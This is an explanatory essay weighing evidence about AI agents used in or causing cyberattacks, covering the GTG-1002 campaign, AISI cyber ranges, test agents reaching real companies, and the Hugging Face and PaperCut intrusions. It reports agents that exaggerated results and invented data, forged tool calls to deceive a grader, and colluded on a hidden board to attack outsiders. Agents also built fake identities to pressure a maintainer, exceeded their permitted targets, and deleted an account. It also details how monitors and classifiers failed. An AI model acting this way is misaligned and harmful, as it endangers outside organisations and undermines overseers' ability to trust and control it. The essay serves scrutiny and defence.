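False reports can also mislead people who use an agent to break into systems. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company says its investigation confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

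During the campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report doesn't give the number of false claims.

It is also unclear how carefully the operators checked Claude's findings. In one example, Claude works for one to four hours, and a person then spends two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. That is little time to test claims, though the operators may have done more checking elsewhere.

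Outside researchers soon questioned Anthropic's account, as BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). In an article collected by the AI Incident Database, the researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that "the threat actors aren't inventing something new here." *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* points out that the hackers relied on common open-source tools that defenders already know. This is a reason to doubt that Claude made the attacks much more effective, but not to doubt that they happened.

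The same article raises the possibility that Claude invented some of the information it supposedly stole. Outsiders would struggle to check this because Anthropic's report doesn't name the victims or list technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own logs.

Anthropic is well placed to know what the operators asked Claude to do, because the requests passed through its service. There were thousands of them, at times several per second, which is good evidence that software was sending them, since nobody types that fast. But their speed isn't evidence that an intrusion succeeded. Anthropic writes that it can see only how people use Claude, so confirming a break-in takes evidence from the victim. The company notified the affected organisations and says it confirmed several intrusions, but it hasn't published how it did so. The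 public has good reason to believe that the campaign took place, but has to rely on Anthropic's word for which attacks worked.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) reports that later operations were more autonomous, but that people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

### When agents leave things out

An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. In Smyth's tests, Grok 4.6 made explicit false claims in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in another 65.9% it didn't mention that it had skipped files. Someone who checked only for false statements would have rated it the most honest model, although it misled users in about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews.

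In a more serious case, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, agents falsified the record itself. Some of OpenAI's agents expected the program scoring them to read their transcripts, and they tried different ways of tampering with those transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. The true number may be higher, since METR may not have recognised every fake.

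A tool call in a transcript is therefore weaker evidence if the agent could have written it itself. In the plumber example, an agent that can edit its own log could add both the payment request and the reply accepting it. The record is more reliable if the harness saves each call when running it, in a place the agent can't edit.

An agent's written reasoning can leave things out too, so reasoning that doesn't mention a forbidden action is only weak evidence that the agent didn't take it. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests that examined activity inside the model while it was breaking rules and found signs of concealment even when its written reasoning contained none. The same notes report large reductions in important omissions and in misleading claims about the model's own actions.

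Sometimes an agent makes a false statement because the company that deploys it told it to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often lied when a developer's instructions called for it. A business could instruct its agent to deny a mistake to a customer.

### When a report is useful

An agent's report is useful when it includes enough detail for someone to check it. "I paid the plumber" gives the user little to check. If the report includes the account, amount, time and payment reference, the bank can find the transaction or establish that it doesn't exist. Such details are not evidence by themselves. The airline agent in Advani's study gave an exact amount for a refund that the database didn't contain.

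The same applies to a claimed break-in. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude kept files listing the systems it had found, the login details it had collected and the data it had taken. Given Claude's record of exaggeration, an entry in those files doesn't prove that Claude got in. But an investigator could use it to work out which organisation to ask and which logs to compare. An agent may also be wrong about what it reached, for instance if it mistakes a real system for part of a test.

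When an agent says it made a payment, asking "Did you really do it?" adds little evidence because the answer comes from the same model. Asking for the payment reference and searching the transcript for it is more useful. If the reference appears in the agent's message but in none of the tool results, the model may well have made it up.

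## What does a test in a closed environment show?

A test in a closed environment can show what an agent can do under the conditions the testers chose. It is weaker evidence of what the agent can do on live systems, because test conditions are often easier than real ones and testers may switch off safeguards that customers can't. In 2026, several supposedly closed tests turned out to have an internet connection, and agents broke into real companies while their testers thought the agents were attacking invented ones.

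### How a cyber test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of its tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. A common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, which human security experts also use for training.

1. The testers invent a company and build its network, leaving weaknesses for the agent to find.
2. They hide a piece of secret text, the flag, on a machine that the agent can't open at the start.
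3. The harness gives the agent a goal, tools and a limit on time, text or the number of attempts.
4. The agent works alone until it submits the flag, gives up or reaches the limit.
5. A program compares the submitted text with the flag.

The flag is a planted marker, so the testers don't have to rely on the agent's own report. If it consists of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, the chance of guessing it in one try is

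$$\frac{1}{16^{32}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-39}$$

An agent that submits the right text has therefore almost certainly obtained it from somewhere, but it may have found a copy that the testers forgot to delete instead of breaking in. To rule this out, testers need the transcript and the range's logs.

### An attack in 32 steps

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company's network. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Claude Mythos reportedly did so in 6 of 10 by May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a secondary account whose figures are marked as provisional. Both models now have successors.

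Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5 and from 26% to 88% for Claude Mythos. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about one time in six.

AISI also uses 95 shorter tasks that each test a narrower skill, such as cryptography or attacking websites. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level ones on average, far more than its 20% on the range. One likely reason is that errors add up over a long attack. If an agent had the same chance $q$ of getting each step right, with no second tries, it would complete the range 20% of the time when

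$$q^{32} = 0.20, \quad \text{so} \quad q = 0.20^{1/32} \approx 0.95$$

Raising $q$ from 95% to 98.4% would triple the completion rate to 60%, so a small gain in reliability can produce a large jump in completed attacks. These figures are not estimates of any model's skill, because real agents can retry a failed step.

Ranges differ from live networks in several ways.

| | In a typical range | On a live system |
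|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Usually nobody responds to the attack | Staff or software may notice and block it |
| Weaknesses | The builders know that a route to the flag exists | There may be no route that the agent can find |
| Safeguards | Testers may switch off the vendor's filters | Customers normally get the product with its filters on |
| Budget | The testers pay, and a failed attempt costs only computing time | A failed attempt may alert the target or cost the attacker an account |
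| Legal consequences | None, because the testers control the network | Breaking in is usually a crime |

A test's result also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Attempts against a real company wouldn't be independent, because the first failure could prompt the staff to fix the vulnerability.

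GPT-5.5's result is good evidence that the model can sometimes link dozens of steps into an attack without human help, but it does not mean that the model could break into one in five companies. Tech Jacks Solutions also reports that Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about 3 of 10 attempts. That suggests the model has some skill with such systems, but not that an agent could get network access to a real plant.

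### Attacks that nobody asked for

Testers can also use simulations to see whether an agent goes beyond its task. In September 2026, AISI published results for a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for detecting and blocking hacking (its cyber classifiers) switched off. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. Without being asked to, Astra completed one on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

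The result is good evidence that Astra was more willing than Sol to attack outsiders in this setting, or better at completing such attacks. The 29.2% figure is a poor estimate of how often a customer's agent would attack outsiders, since customers' products have filters and most of their tasks don't involve hacking.

OpenAI's system card for Astra also describes independent tests with simulated attacks on the people who maintain open-source software. Astra created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission but carried on without a human's approval. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for leaving these findings out of its launch announcement, which portrays Astra as much better behaved than Sol. Astra did receive fewer flags than Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding work. Both results could be right, because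 ordinary coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone.

### A prototype taken for an attack

People can also mistake laboratory work for a real attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand money. PromptLock used a downloadable OpenAI model to write some of its code as it ran.

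ESET had found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. ESET wrote that the program looked like a proof of concept and that it had not seen it in a real attack, but the headline "the first AI ransomware" was easy to misread. Researchers at New York University then recognised PromptLock as their own prototype, which they had uploaded while testing it.

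ESET was right that the program existed and used a language model. But a copy of a harmful program is evidence only that someone wrote it. Evidence that someone used it against a victim would be a ransom demand, locked files or a log from the affected computer.

### Anthropic's tests that reached real companies

The opposite mistake, in which testers take a real system for a simulated one, does more harm because the agent may be damaging a real company. Anthropic looked for such cases in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

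All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges in an environment from Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a slightly different account from a source, who said that the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on the procedures. Either way, Anthropic's instructions were wrong, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until the review.

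| Model | What it reached | What it wrote about the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A company that shared the invented target's name, including login details and a database with several hundred rows of live data | That it was real, but part of the exercise | None of the runs stopped because the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | Fifteen outside systems that installed its harmful package, then a security company's live database | That it was simulated | The session timed out |
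| An internal research model, one run | The application and cloud accounts of an unrelated company | That it was simulated, and later that it was real | It stopped after recognising a real company |

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure the chance that Claude will attack a real system when it can reach one, because Anthropic counted every run that could have had internet access. In most of those runs, Claude may have had no working connection or no reason to use it.

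Claude used basic, well-known techniques in all three incidents, but the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not noticed anything. A company's statement that it has seen no sign of a break-in is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Real defences partly worked against Mythos 5. The Python directory PyPI automatically removed the harmful package after about an hour, but by then the security company's malware scanner had run it and leaked login details.

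A test range without defenders is easier to enter than a well-guarded network, but some real companies' networks may be no harder to enter than the range.

### Did the models know that the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise because it believed they were simulated. It said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims on what Claude wrote in its reasoning.

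For the new assessment, Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the recorded transcripts. They changed the evidence or added a question, then counted how often the models acted differently.

Mythos 5 had considered early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the certificates that secured its connections, although they were genuine. The researchers then showed each tool result from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly stated that conclusion in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

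The researchers also restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its plan and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. In 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, it wrote that the target might be real, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the stronger evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of restarts.

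Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When the researchers asked whether the target was a real company, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also claimed to have permission 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission, it answered every time that it had no permission.

| What the researchers added | Restarts in which Opus 4.7 went on using the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
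| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

So evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission changed its behavior, but more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A clear list of permitted targets in the original instructions might have prevented this attack. In one of the four runs, the model also deleted a user's account, which Anthropic's July post didn't mention.

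The internal research model looked best in July because it stopped on its own. But when Anthropic restarted it from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of restarts, so the original stop was probably lucky. It might still have stopped eventually. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance, the chance of stopping within a hundred actions would be

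$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 43\%$$

Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

The test's design also contributed. The research model looked for other targets after its assigned target shut down automatically, leaving it with a task it couldn't complete. When the researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. A reminder of which systems were in scope also helped. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

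These experiments are limited because another Claude model made up the tool results in the longer restarts, and language models graded much of the output. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single percentage.

Anthropic also built a new simulated version of the Mythos 5 case to test its later models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. The same doubt applies to AISI's figures for Astra.

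### The case that the first review missed

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July review had missed. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that the break-in had gone undetected for months.

The model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work because Anthropic had set up the harness incorrectly. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it got into another organisation's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. Its reasoning mostly described the machines as part of the exercise and never addressed whether it had permission.

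Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The second search is much better evidence than the first that there are no more serious cases, but it could still have missed one. It covered only the transcripts that Anthropic collected, and it relied on a Claude model to recognise real break-ins that another Claude model might have described as simulated. Outsiders can check only part of the account. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR has agreed to investigate with wide access to records and staff. Casar (2026), a US congressman, complained to Anthropic on 2 September that it had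 not released the logs he had requested. He also asked how often models used inside the company had acted outside their permitted environment.

### Google, Meta and OpenAI

Other companies had similar incidents in Irregular's tests. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. One had the same name as the invented target, and Gemini got in by guessing a password. It entered the other two with login details it had found in public code repositories. Google confirmed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it.

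Google says Gemini believed the sites were part of the test and stopped itself each time before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Anthropic had to withdraw a similar statement about what its models believed, so Google's claim about Gemini's belief needs more support than Gemini's own reasoning. The claim that Gemini stopped itself is easier to check, because the three companies' logs should show when the access ended.

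Meta has also disclosed an incident, and says its model did not escape from a secure environment or carry out an advanced attack. OpenAI reported that its models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in a test by Irregular.

In these cases, models from several companies that were given a hacking task and an open connection attacked real systems they came across. The behaviour therefore isn't specific to one developer's models. However, an Irregular spokesperson said the same problem had affected all the companies, so the cases don't amount to four independent failures of control.

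### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what the team found in 122 runs of one cyber challenge, with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

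| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs influenced each other, so 21% isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from a sustained effort by one agent.

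That agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

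The word "unprompted" in Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* needs some care, because AISI had prompted the hacking itself by giving the agents a hacking challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive or attack real people, or told them not to. AISI's instructions also wrongly led agents in some runs to conclude that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents in other runs behaved the same way although they had everything they needed to solve it.

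Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets, given that they had open internet access and the classifiers were disabled. He is right that no technical barrier stopped them. The deception is more informative, because AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in its tests.

The evidence for this incident is unusually good. A network alert revealed it, the transcripts showed the agents' actions, and GitHub confirmed that some of those actions broke its terms of service. But AISI can't say when the agents realised they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the situation was fictional.

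### Would the usual safeguards have prevented this?

Anthropic claimed in July that the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in the Irregular tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that its models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, both in those tests and at AISI. The models in the Irregular tests still had their safety training, but this alone was not enough to prevent the attacks.

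In September, Anthropic reported how several safeguards would have handled the three main incidents.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New monitors that block actions as they happen | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| The classifiers in Claude Code's automatic mode | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the Mythos 5 incident |

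The last monitor failed because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A safeguard that relies on the model's reasoning can repeat the model's mistakes.

The claim is therefore plausible for a customer using Fable 5, at least for attacks like these. But Anthropic tested its own safeguards, and it used incidents it already knew about, which are easier to recognise than new attacks. Fable 5 is also newer than Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show what would have stopped a customer's copy of Opus 4.7 in April. A direct test would run the same challenge many times with the safeguards on and off, in a network that really was closed.

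It is harder to say whether classifiers would have stopped the agent in AISI's test. They might have caught the harmful code but missed a friendly message from a fake reviewer, because it looks much like ordinary messages between programmers.

Safeguards on public products have also failed, as when the GTG-1002 hackers used Claude Code. And a vendor's filters protect only the service the vendor runs. PromptLock was built around a downloadable model, which anyone can run on their own computer without those filters.

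## Have AI agents broken into real systems?

In 2026, attackers used publicly available agents to break into hundreds of organisations, which is evidence of what people can do with these tools. That year, agents that AI companies were testing also broke into companies that nobody had told them to attack. Those break-ins are evidence of how far an agent may go to finish a task, though in the best-documented cases the models were running without some of their usual safeguards, as in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

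### The attack on PaperCut servers

On 31 August 2026, an attacker began using AI agents to break into servers that run PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to manage and charge for printing. GreyNoise, a security company that tracks attacks across the internet, found at least 440 compromised servers in 48 countries and identified 395 organisations that ran them. GreyNoise thinks the attacker probably speaks Russian.

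The attacker used hundreds of agents, which ran in OpenAI's Codex harness on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI's training and filters couldn't have stopped the attack, because the attacker didn't use an OpenAI model. GreyNoise doesn't describe what safeguards, if any, the DeepSeek model had.

The agents got much further into some organisations than others.

| What the agents obtained | Servers | Share of the 440 |
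|---|---|---|
| Entry to the PaperCut server | 440 | 100% |
| Login details | 280 | 64% |
| Deeper secrets from the server or the organisation's network | 147 | 33% |
| Full control of the organisation's Windows network | 12 | 3% |

With full control, an attacker can manage every user account and computer on the network. In these 12 cases, the agents also copied the organisation's whole store of login details. The attacker left many servers alone after getting in, so the 3% doesn't measure how often the agents failed. In some cases the attacker returned several days later and took over the network. GreyNoise attributes those delays to the attacker's inaction, so the attacker may not yet have returned to some of the other organisations.

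Good defences did help at least once, when a firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack.

GreyNoise's breakdown by industry lists 204 victims in education. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* describes these victims as organisations, but the figures for all industries add up to 440, so they must be servers. Education's share is probably large because many PaperCut customers are in education.

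The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in 3 hours and 55 minutes, and had full control of that victim's network about two hours and twenty minutes later. When the main campaign started the next morning, the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. The 26 seconds is weak evidence of what AI added, because an ordinary script can also attack many servers at once. The four hours of preparation are stronger evidence, because the agents did most of the work of developing and testing the attack in that time. However, PaperCut had published a warning four days earlier, which gave them a head start.

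A person still directed the campaign. GreyNoise told SC Media that the agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks on their own, with "a handful of perceived human interruptions". The attacker gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but GreyNoise's country figures include 20 servers in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa.

GreyNoise describes this as agents departing from what the attacker wanted, though it doesn't know why. Another possibility is that the agents followed the target list correctly, but some of the 20 servers were on it because of a database error. The attacker used a downloaded database to look up each internet address's country, and such databases contain mistakes.

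### How could GreyNoise know?

GreyNoise runs a network of sensors, machines it puts on the internet to attract attackers. It had been following this attacker's main internet address since early July. A sensor can record an attack on itself, but not what happens on a school's server or in the attacker's own files. GreyNoise's timeline includes events that a sensor could not record, such as the times, to the second, when the attacker created a workspace, added invented users to a practice network, and received a prompt asking for permission to continue.

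GreyNoise almost certainly had another source for these details, such as the attacker's files, but doesn't identify one in its summary of the investigation. Readers therefore have to take GreyNoise's word for the total of 440 and the use of a DeepSeek model.

Other evidence supports part of the account. According to SC Media, a second security company, Blackpoint, recovered files from a directory that the attacker had left exposed, including a memory tool that let agents carry information from one run to the next and a program for coordinating agents. Blackpoint's findings make it much more likely that AI agents took part. However, if GreyNoise read the same directory, a false entry in it could have misled both companies.

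Statements from PaperCut and others are good evidence for a narrower claim, that the two PaperCut weaknesses were real and attackers were using them. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* reports that PaperCut warned of real break-ins on 27 August, and that the security company Huntress found evidence of attacks on two of its customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added both weaknesses to its list of those that attackers are known to use, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026).

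The PaperCut break-ins are poor evidence about the AI campaign. The first came at least four days before the attacker in GreyNoise's report set up a workspace. PaperCut also described intruders who installed commercial remote-access programs, while GreyNoise lists other tools. More than one attacker was probably using the same weaknesses, so a school that finds an intruder on its PaperCut server can't assume the intruder was an AI agent.

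GreyNoise published traces that organisations can look for, including the attacker's network addresses and the name of an account the agents created. This makes its report easier to check than Anthropic's report on the GTG-1002 hackers, which included none. A school that finds one of those addresses in its own log has evidence from outside GreyNoise that it was a victim of this campaign.

The attacker's goal is still unknown. GreyNoise couldn't tell whether the attacker would steal more data, demand ransoms or pass the access on to someone else. GreyNoise and other companies worked to notify the victims.

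### An attacker's own session logs

In a case that became public in June 2026, the security company OpenAnalysis received a compromised server and found complete installations of Claude and Codex on it, including the agents' own session histories. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions and the compromise of at least 14 companies. The attacker had been copying the installations, histories included, between servers that other people could also reach.

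The attacker used Claude for most of the work, giving it targets, login details and often vague instructions. Claude planned the steps, searched for data and wrote a report on each victim. The attacker used Codex less, for tasks such as reviewing reports and answering questions about criminal markets. Codex refused some requests, including one to scan live targets without authorisation and one to print a secret key.

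This case is more useful than the PaperCut campaign for judging products on sale, because the attacker used Claude and Codex themselves, not only the software around them. The vendors' safeguards had some effect, since Codex refused requests and the recovered logs record policy violations, but the safeguards didn't prevent the break-ins. VPNCentral doesn't give the model versions, so a reader can't tell whether today's models would behave the same way.

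The sessions are strong evidence of what the attacker asked for and what the agents tried, because people don't usually fake 1,000 sessions, and these also contained the attacker's CV and job applications. They are weaker evidence that each break-in succeeded, because Claude wrote the victim reports and had exaggerated its results in the GTG-1002 campaign. A tool result that shows a company's real invoices is much better evidence than a claim of access in Claude's report.

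The prompts also described the attacks as authorised security tests, so an investigator who read only the transcripts could have taken them for legitimate work. Only the companies could confirm whether they had agreed to the tests, and VPNCentral's account doesn't include confirmation from any of the 14.

VPNCentral also describes an earlier case in which, according to Anthropic, a criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort money. The operation targeted at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Targeted organisations were not necessarily compromised, so adding these 17 to the 14 could overstate the number of break-ins.

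### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents breaking into a real system without anyone's instruction was at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given its agents a hacking test called ExploitGym, and they attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and moved through several groups of internal servers. The company found no sign that anyone had altered the public models and datasets on its site. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Hugging Face's later technical report states that the only customer material the agents accessed was solutions to hacking tests, held in five datasets.

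On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that it was dealing with an automated agent, because thousands of actions came from many short-lived computing environments, but it didn't know which model was behind them. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal evaluation, as the software company Elastic recounts in its analysis.

After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. The two companies had identified the same credentials from different records, which is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were the intruders.

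#### Where the 17,600 actions come from

Reports of the attack often cite about 17,000 actions in Hugging Face's logs. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's detailed timeline, gives the source of this figure in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The company recovered about 17,600 actions, dated from 9 to 13 July, from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox the agents had been using. The list is therefore closer to a transcript than to a system log, although Hugging Face, the victim, assembled it.

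That averages one action every 22 seconds over four and a half days. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune. The total shows how much the agents tried to do but is a poor measure of the damage they did.

The outside sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a company that rents out computing power. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed to Axios that OpenAI's agents had reached the sandbox. He said that the customer had left it open to anyone on the internet and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform. A source told Axios that the sandbox was connected to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym, but Modal declined to comment on the connection.

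So several organisations hold separate pieces of the story.

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alerts and internal records | Hugging Face | That someone got in, and which data and credentials they reached | Which model it was |
| The log of about 17,600 actions | Hugging Face, which recovered it from the outside sandbox | What the agents tried, and when | Anything they did from elsewhere |
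| Confirmation of access to the sandbox | Modal | That the agents used a customer's system | Whose system it was |
| Transcripts and messages between agents | OpenAI | Which models took part, and the reasons they wrote down | How much harm the attack did |

#### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI also let three outsiders examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They describe the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

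Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack. Because of a fault in the test, many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack the next day, after one found a way in.

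No person told the agents to do this, and their instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in the software they were testing. But other agents on the board sent them requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions. One OpenAI researcher told the reviewers that training had taught the agents to work with other agents in some situations, which could help explain why so many joined.

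The written reasoning of OpenAI's agents also differs from what Anthropic found in its own cases. Mythos 5 had written that its targets were simulated. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group, so a mistaken belief that the target was fake can't explain why they took part.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to Sol. OpenAI told Fortune that none of the models that exploited Hugging Face was intended for public release, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% figure. Both could be accurate if the Sol agents helped on the message board and only the research model entered Hugging Face's systems, but Wijk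 and colleagues don't make that distinction.

Hugging Face and the reviewers also disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, a reasonable guess from their actions alone, since they opened the datasets that held the solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The reviewers had better evidence, though an agent's written reasons may not be its real ones.

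The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret text that each task required, but they held back because they believed the scoring program would also read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked a company to get round this check, which, as far as the reviewers know, OpenAI had never built.

#### What the review leaves open

The review is good evidence of which models took part and how the agents worked together, but it doesn't independently confirm the damage. It didn't cover the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check it. OpenAI's report drew partly on their findings, so where the two agree, they may be relying on the same work.

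OpenAI chose and supplied the data. To test how complete it was, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published text, but the reviewers state that, apart from the cuts they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

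METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they considered whether a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

A larger problem is that nobody could read all the material. The reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, so copies of a model that had taken part in the attack were helping to investigate it. They caught Sol making mistakes and taking the attackers' point of view, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Hugging Face also relied on a language model, GLM-5.2, to analyse its log of the attack. The company had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands.

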